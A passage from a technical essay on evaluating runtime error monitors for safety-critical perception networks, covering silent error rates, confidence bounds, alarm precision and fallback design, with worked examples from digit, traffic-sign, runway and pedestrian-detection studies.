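Treating an unfamiliar input as a likely error is justified when the object belongs to a class that the network doesn't know, because every answer is then wrong. The simulated detector of Guérin and colleagues therefore had a precision of 1 in all 18 new-class scenarios.

A second argument concerns which labels are available. Guérin and colleagues favour the OMS setting partly because its results are easy to compute by running the network on existing labelled data sets. However, those labels cover only conditions that somebody thought to test. A vehicle will eventually meet something that isn't in any test set, and a count of past errors gives no information about that case.

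Even Li and colleagues, who reject most OOD detection as answering the wrong question, acknowledge this difficulty. They tried to address it by giving a network for keyboards and porcupines an extra class for "anything else", trained on cups and skyscrapers. The network assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but it couldn't reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes. An extra class works if future surprises resemble its training examples, but Li and colleagues point out that in autonomous driving each surprise is different.

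A novelty alarm can also be useful when the prediction was correct. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes how OOD detection can trigger retraining and an update of the safety case. If a fleet of cars produces many alarms in a new city, its engineers have reason to doubt that their test data represent current use, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

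Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured how much it helps to know the threat in advance. They used the same nine kinds of threat as the 2022 experiment and scored 24 monitors by their ability to reject wrong predictions. Before each test, they set the monitor's threshold on one of four collections of images:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat in the coming test
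- familiar images and examples of the eight other threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats

The thresholds worked best with the second collection, which contained examples of the coming threat. Examples of the eight other threats did not work as well. When the collection included them, adding examples of the coming threat made no significant difference, because the other images far outnumbered those examples.

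For engineers who don't know what inputs to expect, Dang and colleagues recommend using only familiar images to set the threshold, and choosing the one that maximises the g-mean. This is the square root of recall times specificity, where specificity is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts. In 116 of 864 runs, their first criterion, the F1 score, produced a threshold that rejected every test image.

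Dang and colleagues say the mixed collections failed because different threats spread the monitor's scores in different ways. For example, some threats change an image a great deal but leave the prediction correct, while an adversarial attack can cause an error with a barely visible change. A threshold that suits the whole mixture may therefore suit no single threat. Dang and colleagues conclude that engineers can't expect comparable performance against unforeseen threats, and that earlier evaluations may have been too optimistic because many assumed knowledge of the threat.

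This weakens any claim that an OMS test is enough on its own. Wrong predictions are the right thing to measure, but the test measures them only under the conditions in its test set. Guérin and colleagues themselves recommend adding OOD images to OMS tests, which seems clearly right. Under untested conditions, an alarm from a novelty detector is at least a reason for caution, although nobody can say how often that caution will be warranted.

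One compromise is to use both kinds of detector. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a benchmark on recordings of brain activity, reports that they catch different failures. Methods that model the data flagged unfamiliar recordings, while methods that use the classifier flagged uncertain predictions, including some on familiar recordings. Li and colleagues found less benefit with photographs, where adding a distance score to a confidence score helped for some networks and data sets but gave no clear advantage for others.

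### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tried such a combination on a network that locates the runway in images from an approaching aircraft. They divide monitoring into three tasks and built a simple monitor for each:

- The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system. The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude fall within the specified approach cone, using data that other sensors would provide.
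- The OOD monitor computes four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and raises an alarm if any of them is extreme by the standard of the training images.
- The OMS monitor is a box monitor on the last layer before the output. The researchers built its boxes from correct detections only.

Dario and colleagues reserve the term "OOD monitor" for checks on the input data alone. They put all activation monitors in the OMS category, including those that other researchers call OOD detectors. Activations depend on both the image and the network's interpretation of it, so an alarm can't show which of the two is unusual.

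They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. A prediction counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or reported a runway that wasn't there. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. In the table below, the first three columns give the reported shares of all test images, and the last two are calculated from them by division.

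| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct predictions rejected | Error rate given an alarm | Error rate given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – | 20% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 20% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 20% |
| OMS (boxes) | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% | 18% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% | 18% |

Most of the three monitors' apparent safety gain comes from how many images they reject. Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other, since together they catch almost half of the errors (9.7% of all images). But they also reject about 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would catch about 41% of the errors (8.2% of all images).

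In one realistic case, shown in the last two columns, an image with familiar brightness, saturation, entropy and edges was hardly more likely to be classified correctly than an unfamiliar one. Familiar activations were more informative. The error rate was 38% when the box monitor raised an alarm and 18% when it was silent, but the monitor caught only a fifth of all errors. Dario and colleagues say that the availability achieved so far isn't sufficient for safety-critical use.

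A second experiment used test images degraded by excessive brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three levels of severity. The OOD monitor caught most errors in many of these tests, but often by rejecting nearly every image. In medium fog, the network was wrong on 26.1% of the images and the monitor rejected 78.6%. Most of the rejected images were in the "unfamiliar but right" region, meaning the network had classified them correctly.

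The box monitor had the opposite problem. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images, but the monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of the images, so it was silent on about 94% of the wrong predictions, although the images were plainly unlike the training data. One possible reason is that the monitor checks the activations for each runway the network detects, so there may be none to check when noise hides the runway and the network reports nothing. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out obviously unusual images first and using the box monitor on the rest.

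Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) use almost the same name for a different property in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They call an input out-of-model-scope if the network's activations lack the features on which its predictions normally rely, such as runway edges and markings. Their network estimates the positions of the four runway corners in an image. They decompose its activations into 512 recurring components, and a small classifier checks which are present. Using only 34 components, the classifier scored a random image with a runway higher than a random image without any runway corners about 96% of the time.

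That is a good result for detecting a missing runway. No answer can be right on such images, so the test resembles one with new classes. The test doesn't show whether the monitor notices wrong predictions on images that do contain the runway. The network's median error on those images was 1.9 pixels but the mean was 4.4, so some errors were large. According to Valentin and colleagues, an error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres.

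## How often is the network wrong while the monitor is silent?

If a planner trusts the network whenever the monitor is silent, the dangerous errors are the wrong predictions that raise no alarm. The miss rate, P(silent | error), divides these silent errors by all errors. The silent error rate, P(error | silent), divides them by all images on which the monitor is silent, and the joint rate, P(error and silent), divides them by all images. In the invented test of 1,000 images, 20 silent errors give a joint rate of 2%.

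### Formulas and claims

The miss rate is 1 − recall, and multiplying it by the network's error rate gives the joint rate:

P(error and silent) = P(error) × (1 − recall)

By the definition of conditional probability, dividing the joint rate by the probability of silence gives the silent error rate:

P(error | silent) = P(error) × (1 − recall) / P(silent)

For the invented test, that is 0.04 × 0.5 / 0.95, or 2.1%. Dividing both sides by P(error) shows how much silence adds to what the engineers already know about the network's accuracy:

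P(error | silent) / P(error) = (1 − recall) / (1 − alarm rate)

If a monitor raises alarms at random, its recall equals its alarm rate, and the network is wrong as often during silence as it is overall. If alarms are rare, the error rate during silence is lower than the overall rate by a fraction roughly equal to the recall. A monitor with few alarms therefore needs a recall of about 90% for errors to be ten times less likely during silence than overall.

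Each rate supports a different claim. The miss rate measures how well the monitor works as a barrier to errors, but not how many errors the network makes. The planner in the motorway example needs the silent error rate. The joint rate measures how often, across the whole operation, an error reaches the planner without an alarm, and engineers can compare it with a limit on failures for the whole vehicle.

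A monitor can achieve a low joint rate simply by rejecting most images, because few errors can then occur while it is silent. For example, the three runway monitors of Dario and colleagues together almost halved the joint rate but barely lowered the silent error rate.

### The digit monitor in full

Cheng and colleagues report three percentages for their MNIST monitor: the network's error rate, the share of images that raise an alarm, and the share of those alarms that fall on misclassified images. They don't report recall or the silent error rate, but both can be calculated from these three percentages. The counts below are a reconstruction based on MNIST's standard test set of 10,000 images. With 119 errors in that set, whole numbers of images reproduce all the printed percentages to within one unit in the last digit.

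| γ | Alarms | Errors with an alarm | Silent images | Silent errors | Recall | Joint rate | Silent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 119 | 0% | 1.19% | 1.19% |
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 9,234 | 37 | 69% | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 9,799 | 75 | 37% | 0.75% | 0.77% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 9,940 | 100 | 16% | 1.00% | 1.01% |

At γ = 0, for example, the monitor raises an alarm on 766 images, of which 82 are errors. That leaves 119 − 82 = 37 errors among the 10,000 − 766 = 9,234 silent images, or 0.40%. Silence is useful evidence here because this error rate is about a third of the 1.19% rate across all images, but the monitor also raises 684 alarms on correct predictions.

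Raising γ to 2 removes nearly all of those false alarms, and almost a third of the remaining alarms fall on errors, compared with about a tenth at γ = 0. Cheng and colleagues present this as a success, and the alarms did improve, but the monitor now misses 84% of the errors. The network's predictions are correct 98.81% of the time overall and 98.99% of the time when the monitor is silent. A safety case that offered this silence as evidence of correctness would rely almost entirely on the accuracy of the network.

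No monitor could do much better with only 60 alarms. Even if all 60 had fallen on errors, 59 errors would have remained among the 9,940 silent images, a rate of 0.59%. A monitor that rarely raises an alarm can greatly reduce the error rate among silent images only if the network makes fewer errors than the monitor raises alarms.

The same calculation doesn't work for the traffic-sign results, because the monitor covers only the stop sign whereas the network's error rate of 3.27% covers all 43 classes. At γ = 3, multiplying the alarm rate by the share of errors among alarms gives 2.50%, and dividing that by 3.27% would give a meaningless recall of 76%.

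### From a count to a bound

The 37 silent errors at γ = 0 come from one sample of 10,000 digits, and another sample would have given a somewhat different number. A safety case needs an upper bound on the silent error rate that allows for this variation. *Learn then Test* (2021), a paper on statistical guarantees for predictive algorithms, points out that the error rate of accepted predictions has to be estimated only on the cases that pass the threshold. For a monitor, those are the images on which it stays silent, so the bound has to be computed from them alone.

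Suppose engineers label *m* randomly chosen silent images and find *k* errors. If the true silent error rate were *p*, the probability of finding at most *k* errors would be

P(at most *k* errors) = Σ C(*m*, *i*) · *p*^*i* · (1 − *p*)^(*m* − *i*), summed over *i* = 0, 1, …, *k*

where C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of *m*. This probability falls as *p* rises. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the value of *p* at which it has fallen to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a sample with so few errors would turn up less than 5% of the time. Engineers who always use this method will set the bound too low in at most one sample in twenty, which is the meaning of "95% confidence".

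For the reconstructed MNIST counts, the bounds are 0.53% at γ = 0, 0.93% at γ = 1 and 1.19% at γ = 2. Without a monitor, the bound on the error rate is 1.38%.

These figures apply if the engineers fixed γ before they looked at the images. Cheng and colleagues instead choose γ on the validation set, and the best-looking of several results is usually partly due to luck. Engineers can correct for this by computing the bound on fresh images or by dividing the permitted 5% failure probability among all the candidates (the Bonferroni correction). With three candidates, each bound gets a failure probability of 1.67%, and the bound for γ = 0 rises from 0.53% to 0.57%.

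The correction makes little difference here because the sample is large. With small samples it can make certification impossible, as Gogulapati (2026) found in *ShiftGuard*, which compares several scores for deciding when to accept a classifier's prediction on CIFAR-10. Gogulapati divided the 5% allowed chance of a wrong certification among 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. Showing an error rate below 5% takes 59 accepted images without an error for a single threshold fixed in advance, but 171 with the 315 combinations.

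One of his scores is close to an activation monitor. It measures how far the activations lie from their average for correctly classified images of the predicted class. With 250 labelled images for calibration, no threshold on this distance could be shown to meet the 5% limit. The same was true when the distance was combined with two confidence scores.

With 1,000 calibration images, the best rule used entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. The network made 708 errors on the 10,000 test images. The rule accepted 84.82% of the images, and the error rate among those was 2.05%. This means about 174 errors were silent, so the recall was about 75% and the joint rate was 1.74%. The error rate among accepted images was certified only to be at most 5%. Gogulapati trained one network once on one data set, so the ranking of the scores may not carry over to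 other networks, though the statistical limits of small calibration samples apply to them too.

### The rule of three

The best result engineers can hope for is a sample without any errors. In that case the sum has a single term, (1 − *p*)^*n* for *n* silent images, and setting it to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three: no errors in *n* silent cases supports a silent error rate of at most about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. To claim one error in 10,000 silent predictions, engineers need about 30,000 labelled silent cases and not a single error among them. With one error, the requirement grows to about 47,000 cases, and with two to about 63,000. If the safety case demands 99.99% confidence, even an error-free sample has to contain about 92,000. All the silent digits in the MNIST test together, had the network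 classified every one correctly, would have supported a claim of about 3 in 10,000.

The rule of three applies to any event that didn't occur in a sample. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports no false alarms from a monitor in 100 normal driving scenarios, and concludes with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is no higher than 3.6%. The rule gives 3%. The higher figure matches a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. Neither figure has any bearing on how often the network is wrong while the monitor is silent.

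An error-free sample is also unlikely unless the true silent error rate is well below the claimed rate. If the true rate is one in 20,000, half the claimed rate, the chance of seeing no errors in 30,000 cases is only 22%. At one in 100,000, it is 74%. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how likely a finite sample is to produce a certificate. A single system with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 accepted examples for an 80% chance of showing that its rate is below 10%. The requirement rises steeply as the true rate approaches the limit. For fifty groups of inputs with separate certificates, each group needs 450 examples if its true rate is 5% and 13,407 if it is 9%.

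All these numbers are valid only if the cases are independent, and video frames aren't. A camera that takes ten images a second delivers 30,000 in 50 minutes, but most show the same vehicles in the same light as the image before. A network that misjudges one unusual trailer will probably do so for dozens of frames in a row. If no such trailer passed during those 50 minutes, the sample contains no errors, and the formula greatly overstates how strong that evidence is. Engineers get closer to independence by taking single frames from many separate drives, or by counting drives instead of frames.

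### Why labels for flagged inputs aren't enough

Labelling flagged images can't show a fleet operator how often the network is wrong while the monitor is silent, however many are labelled. The operator still has good reasons to label them first. Labelling tens of thousands of unflagged images is expensive, whereas the flagged ones are few, contain more errors, and are useful for retraining.

Labels for flagged images give the alarm precision. The monitor's log gives the alarm rate without any labels. The silent error rate depends on both, and on a third number:

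P(error | silent) = (P(error) − alarm rate × alarm precision) / (1 − alarm rate)

The missing number is P(error), the network's overall error rate, which includes the errors nobody has looked at. At γ = 2, labels for the 60 flagged digits would have revealed 19 errors. That result is compatible with any number of errors among the other 9,940 images, from none (100% recall) to all 9,940. The reconstruction above works only because Cheng and colleagues had labels for the whole set and reported the overall error rate.

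To estimate how often the network is wrong while the monitor is silent, engineers have to label a sample of images that the monitor did not flag. Labelling more flagged images only makes the estimate of alarm precision more exact. If the error rate among unflagged images is 0.4%, a random sample will contain on average one error per 250 images. Engineers can find errors sooner by choosing unflagged images on which the network was unsure, but then they must weight each image to account for how likely it was to be chosen, and the simple binomial bound no longer applies.

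### Combining tests with detection in operation

Most safety arguments for perception networks take their failure rate from tests and discuss runtime monitors only qualitatively. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) combines test results and runtime monitoring in one calculation. In its example, a network decides whether an image contains a stop sign, and a safety violation occurs when it overlooks a sign and gives no warning that its output may be wrong. The joint probability of a missed sign and no warning must stay below 0.002, with 99.99% confidence.

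They build up the argument in steps:

- With tests alone, the network must overlook fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images that all contain one.
- The car may leave the conditions for which the engineers designed the network, in this case public streets in Germany. Kläs and colleagues assume a probability of 0.0005 for this and count every such case as a failure. The tests must then show a failure rate of at most 0.0015.
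- A monitor detects 85 of about 200 failures in the test set. The observed recall is 42.5%, but its lower bound at the required confidence is only about 30%. With this credit, the permitted failure rate in the tests rises to 0.0021.
- GPS can reveal that the car has left Germany. If half of the out-of-scope cases arise this way and GPS catches 99% of them, the permitted rate rises to 0.0025.

This is a sound way to credit a monitor, because it relies on labelled failures and counts only as much recall as the sample supports. An activation monitor could fill the role in the third step, but its ability to recognise novelty would not count in the calculation. Kläs and colleagues consider it questionable to quantify advanced out-of-scope detectors, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope. They still recommend them as a "last line of defense".

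The third step multiplies a bound on the failure rate by a bound on the recall. Each bound has a 0.0001 probability of being wrong, so the confidence that both hold is only guaranteed to be at least 99.98%, and Kläs and colleagues don't adjust for this. When both numbers come from the same test set, engineers can avoid the problem by counting silent failures directly. The example has 200 − 85 = 115 silent failures in 100,000 images, which gives an exact upper bound of about 0.0016 on their rate at 99.99% confidence, compared with about 0.0018 from multiplying the two bounds. Multiplying is useful when the failure rate and the recall come from different data.

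Wrong labels weaken either calculation. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, Kläs and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that each wrong label hides a failure, and add 0.001 to the measured rate. The number of overlooked signs in the first step must then be below 64 instead of below 149. Labels with that error rate would be useless for supporting a claim of one silent error in 10,000, because the allowance for bad labels would be ten times the claimed rate.

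A more ambitious proposal is to update the safety argument while the system is running. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) start with a detector for traffic cones that found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106. From these counts they compute three numbers that add up to 1: a belief of 0.956 that the detector performs as claimed, a disbelief of 0.043, and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then increase the uncertainty because the test data may be poor. During operation, they check in each frame whether the share of missed cones within a certain distance exceeds a threshold. Frames that pass raise the belief, and violations lower it at once.

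The check requires the cones' true positions. Herd and colleagues ran it in a simulator, which supplies them, but nothing supplies them on a road. If an activation monitor were used instead, with each silent frame counted as a success and each alarm as a failure, every error the monitor missed would increase the confidence. In the MNIST test at γ = 2, this method would record 60 failures in 10,000 images, about half the true number, and 41 of those 60 would be correct predictions.

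### One rate for every silent input?

The rates so far are averages over all silent inputs. Safety engineers are used to such figures. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) notes that they traditionally fix failure probabilities at design time. But an average can hide large differences between conditions. Suppose the silent error rate is 0.5% by day and 5.5% at night, and 90% of the silent images come from daytime. The pooled rate is then 1%, twice the daytime rate but less than a fifth of the night rate. Priye and colleagues make the same point about systems that are safe on average but unsafe for a particular group of patients.

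Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, call it "naïve" to use the overall test error rate as the estimate for every output. They propose an uncertainty wrapper, a separate program that estimates the probability of an error from the current conditions. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) describe how it works for a pedestrian detector in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*. Engineers choose factors that affect image quality, such as rain or the distance to the pedestrian. A decision tree uses these factors to split labelled data into groups of cases with similar error rates. The engineers then use new labelled data to compute an upper bound on each group's error rate at a chosen confidence level. In operation, the wrapper finds the current image's group and reports its bound.

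An activation monitor is the simplest tree of this kind, with one split and two groups. At γ = 0, the network's error rate is 0.40% in the digit monitor's silent group and 10.7% in its alarm group. Engineers could split the silent group again by daylight, distance or predicted class. A planner could then keep a longer gap at night even when the monitor is silent. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) takes a related approach, using a probabilistic model to compute a confidence score from live measurements of the environment.

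Finer groups need more labels because the rule of three applies to each group separately. For ten groups, each with a claimed silent error rate of one in 10,000, all ten claims hold together with 95% confidence only if each group has about 53,000 error-free cases. This requires 530,000 labelled images in total instead of 30,000. Jöckel and colleagues, who classified blood cells, removed groups with fewer than 50 or 200 data points, depending on the cell type. They had about 2.3 million cells for calibration, but these came from only 33 blood samples, so the cells, like video frames, may not be independent.

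The groups also have sharp boundaries, so a small change in the scene can move an image into a group with a very different bound. Gerber and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian whose distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. They tested five ways of smoothing these jumps. All five worked, but they made the estimates harder to interpret and slower to compute.

The pooled joint rate is the right figure for a limit on failures across a whole fleet, provided that the test images have the same mix of conditions as the driving. A decision about the next few seconds, such as how closely to follow the car ahead, needs the silent error rate for the present conditions. That rate still describes a group of images, so two images taken on the same night at the same distance, with the monitor silent on both, get the same bound even if the network is right about one and wrong about the other.

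## What does an alarm justify?

Engineers can read an alarm as evidence that the input is unfamiliar, that the prediction is wrong, or that the safety guarantee no longer applies. Unfamiliarity is closest to what the monitor checks, but it doesn't determine what the planner should do, because a network may still estimate the distance to an odd-looking lorry accurately. A wrong prediction would be a reason to discard the output, but an alarm only makes an error more likely. To use the alarm in a contract, engineers must read it as evidence that the guarantee no longer applies.

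If a contract's assumption fails, its guarantee may still happen to be true. After an alarm in the motorway example, the reported gap may well be within two metres of the true one, but the planner can no longer rely on it. An alarm can therefore justify a fallback even if nothing has gone wrong.

In the runway experiment of Dario and colleagues, one monitor raises an alarm when the aircraft leaves the specified approach cone, for example by rolling more than 10 degrees to either side. A contract limited to that cone then no longer applies, but they acknowledge that a network can still give correct answers outside the conditions it was designed for.

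An alarm from an activation monitor proves an assumption false only if the assumption is about activations, as in the formal proof that requires them to stay inside a box. If the contract instead assumes that the image comes from the conditions the engineers designed the network for, unusual activations only remove the monitor's support for that assumption, without proving that the conditions have changed. In either case, the planner has to manage without the guarantee. Cheng and colleagues envisage their pattern monitor as an aid to sensor fusion, the step that combines the camera with other sensors, because the vehicle may not be able to trust the network's decision fully.

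### How likely is an error after an alarm?

The probability of an error still matters, because it helps engineers decide how drastic the fallback should be. The share of all images that have both an error and an alarm is P(error) × recall. Dividing by the alarm rate gives the alarm precision:

P(error | alarm) = P(error) × recall / alarm rate

An alarm therefore multiplies the probability of an error by recall divided by the alarm rate. For the digit monitor at γ = 2, recall is 16% and the alarm rate is 0.6%, so the factor is about 27, and the probability rises from 1.19% to 31.66%. Because errors were so rare to begin with, 41 of the 60 alarms in the reconstructed counts still fell on correct predictions.

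Because recall can't exceed 1, the formula also limits precision to at most P(error) / alarm rate. At γ = 0, the digit monitor raised an alarm on 7.66% of the images, so its precision would have been 15.5% even if it had caught every error. Its measured precision was 10.70%.

Improving the network can make the alarms less precise. Suppose engineers reduced the digit classifier's error rate to 0.1%, and the monitor at γ = 2 still caught 16% of the errors and raised an alarm on 0.41% of the correct predictions. Precision would drop from 31.66% to about 4%, because there would be far fewer errors to catch and about as many false alarms.

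Whether a given precision justifies a fallback depends on what the fallback does. Let *p* be the precision, *H* the harm that the fallback prevents when the prediction is wrong, and *h* the harm that it causes when the prediction is right. The fallback reduces expected harm if

*p* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *h*, or equivalently *H* / *h* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

With 19 errors in 60 alarms, the right-hand side is 41/19, or about 2.2. Leaving a slightly longer gap to the car ahead easily meets this condition because it does almost no harm when it is unnecessary, but emergency braking in dense traffic may not meet it.

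### Six errors in eleven alarms

The traffic-sign monitor of Cheng and colleagues seems to do better. At γ = 3 they report a precision of 54.54%, so an alarm would more often than not mean an error. They give only percentages, but all of them fit a set of 240 images to within one unit in the last digit. The counts in this table are therefore a reconstruction:

| γ | Alarms | Errors among the alarms | Reported precision |
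|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 8 | 10.13% |
| 1 | 36 | 7 | 19.44% |
| 2 | 17 | 7 | 41.17% |
| 3 | 11 | 6 | 54.54% |

If these counts are right, the headline figure comes from six errors in eleven alarms. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 83%, and one error more or less would have moved the result to 64% or 45%. The figure rises from γ = 2 to γ = 3 because six images no longer raised an alarm, five of them classified correctly and one wrongly. The rule for choosing a fallback would require *H* / *h* to exceed 3.3 at the lower end of the interval but only 0.2 at the upper end, so the data hardly constrain the decision.

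The smallest total that fits is 240 images, but multiples of 240 fit too. With 480 images there would be 12 errors in 22 alarms, and the interval would still run from about 32% to 76%. Neither interval accounts for the fact that the researchers used the same images to compare values of γ, which tends to make the best value look better than it is.

The numbers are small partly because the test covered only the stop sign. For the same reason, recall can't be calculated from the network's overall error rate, but the reconstruction does give an upper limit. The monitor caught eight errors at γ = 0, so there were at least eight in total. It caught six at γ = 3, so recall at that setting was at most 6/8, or 75%. It may have been much lower, because nobody reported how many errors raised no alarm at any γ.

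### When an alarm stops the brakes

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case in which an alarm prevents a car from braking, rather than making it more cautious. The system, SMIRK, brakes for pedestrians on simulated country roads. It checks for unfamiliar inputs with an autoencoder, a separate network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. A large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the original is unlike the training data. The autoencoder isn't an activation monitor, but the question of what to do after an alarm is the same.

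SMIRK decides in four steps:

1. The radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds.
2. A network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, the autoencoder checks the part of the image around the detection.
4. If that part looks familiar and passes a few plausibility rules, the car brakes with full force.

If the autoencoder rejects the image, SMIRK doesn't brake, and the driver has to deal with whatever is on the road. Later images of the same object can't reverse the rejection.

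This design addresses ghost braking, in which the car brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian, such as a traffic cone. Borg and colleagues rate the severity of this hazard as high and the driver's control over it as very low, because the driver can't counteract the braking. They rate the severity of the other hazard, a missed pedestrian, as very high, but the driver's control over it as high, because the driver can still brake. Every rejection lowers the risk of ghost braking and raises the risk of a missed pedestrian.

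Their independent test, which used simulated people and objects absent from the training data, shows the size of this trade-off. Within 80 metres, the autoencoder cut false detections from 330 to 23 and rejected every cube and pyramid. It also removed 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, all within 50 metres. The share of images within 50 metres in which the system missed the pedestrian rose from 0.18% to 3.2%. This increase is acceptable under the safety case because the limit for misses is 7%, whereas false detections without the autoencoder would have exceeded their limit.

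Of the 3,069 detections that the autoencoder removed, only 307, or 10%, were false. Before the check, about 0.2% of detections were false, so a rejected detection was roughly 46 times as likely to be false as a detection overall. By the rule above, the rejections reduce expected harm only if suppressing one false detection prevents more harm than losing nine correct ones causes. That nine-to-one ratio depends on the test, in which 97% of the images showed a pedestrian. On a road with more traffic cones and fewer people, a larger share of the rejected detections would be false.

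About 92% of the lost detections (2,546) were of men, and the only man in this test was a construction worker. The training images showed men in casual and business clothes. The network correctly detected him as a pedestrian, but the autoencoder also correctly flagged him as unfamiliar, and the prescribed response to that alarm was not to brake for him.

Losing a detection in one image doesn't necessarily cause a collision. Borg and colleagues also ran the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, and SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity every time, including in the four scenarios where the pedestrian was the construction worker. It never braked for the shapes in 13 further scenarios. These results are reassuring, but 25 scenarios are too few to rule out a wrong rejection at a critical moment.

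### Needless fallbacks

Every needless fallback reduces availability, which is a system's ability to carry out its task. The digit monitor raised 41 false alarms in 10,000 images. At that rate, a monitor in a car that processes ten images a second would raise a false alarm about every 24 seconds, if the alarms were evenly spread. That would be tolerable if the car only rechecked its radar, but not if it stopped.

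In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose three measures of a monitor's effect on the whole system. The *safety gain* is the hazard the monitor removes, the *residual hazard* is the hazard that remains, and the *availability cost* is the loss in task performance. They simulated a car meeting a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars, and repeated the scenario 53 times with different image faults. Their monitor checked image contrast and whether detections were consistent from one image to the next, and any alarm stopped the car.

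The monitor looked much better when assessed on individual images than on whole runs. It caught about three quarters of the images with detection errors and raised false alarms on only 6.5% of all images. Without the monitor, about 15% of runs ended in an accident. The monitor prevented only half of these accidents, and it reduced the car's driving time by 80 percentage points because a single false alarm was enough to end a run.

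Even this result is favourable to the monitor, because the simulated car stopped instantly and the safety score counted only collisions with the pedestrian. On a real motorway, a needless stop could cause a rear-end collision. So *H* and *h* in the rule above are both safety quantities, and an engineer can't treat false alarms as merely inconvenient.

Another experiment by Guerin and colleagues, on emergency drone landings, provides a clearer case. A network proposes landing zones from a camera image, and a monitor rejects those that look dangerous. If no zone is left, the drone stops its motors and descends by parachute from wherever it is, possibly onto a road. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when scored on rejecting dangerous zones, but only 0.108 when scored on where the drone would come down. Rejecting a good zone can leave the drone with a worse one or none, and on some images the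 monitor made the outcome less safe.

The same precision can be acceptable where the fallback is harmless. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) tested a monitor for a network that helps a factory worker inspect welds. It flagged images that were too dark, too bright or blurred, with a precision between 0.68 and 0.79. These figures measure how often a flagged image was actually degraded, not how often the network's prediction was wrong, and the researchers still want fewer false alarms. But a person can safely take the time to look at a doubtful weld again.

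### Is there still time?

Recall counts an error as caught as soon as the monitor raises an alarm, even if the vehicle can no longer do anything about it. In one of SMIRK's two collisions in the pedestrian scenarios, for example, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. SMIRK recognised the pedestrian at once and braked, but the car still hit them at 15.99 metres per second. If braking is the fallback, even a correct alarm comes too late in such a situation.

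Waiting for a second or third alarm before acting delays the response, but there is a good reason to consider it. Kaakai and Raffi argue that in a well-designed system a single wrong prediction doesn't lead directly to a hazard, and that persistent failures are the greater concern. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove many false ones, but at ten images a second and 30 metres per second, the vehicle would travel another six metres after the first alarm before responding. It may also remove fewer false alarms than expected, because consecutive images are so similar that a false alarm on one is likely to recur on the next.

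A better solution is to make sure in advance that a fallback will be available. In *model predictive control* (MPC), a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the beginning of each plan. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) adds the requirement that there must always be a fallback plan that leads to a set of states where the system can stay safe even if its own state isn't fully known. For example, a car might always keep enough distance to stop on the hard shoulder if its camera failed, which restricts how it can drive even before any alarm occurs.

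This makes a needless fallback much less dangerous, but the fallback still reduces availability. In the paper's simulations, the monitor sometimes triggered the fallback when the system would have remained safe without it. The method also has no way to return to normal operation afterwards, so one false alarm ends the mission.

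## What do conformal and other statistical bounds on recall guarantee?

A fallback can help only if the monitor raises an alarm on the error. Recall is the fraction of errors that trigger an alarm, but engineers observe it on a limited number of errors, so a good result may be partly luck. A safety case that counts the monitor as a barrier therefore needs a lower bound on recall. Engineers can get one by testing a finished monitor on a sample of errors, or by using the sample to set the alarm threshold.

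### Testing a finished monitor

Suppose engineers have fixed the monitor, including its threshold, and then collect *n* independent errors of the network. If the true recall is *r*, the monitor catches all *n* with probability *r*ⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the recall at which this probability falls to 5%:

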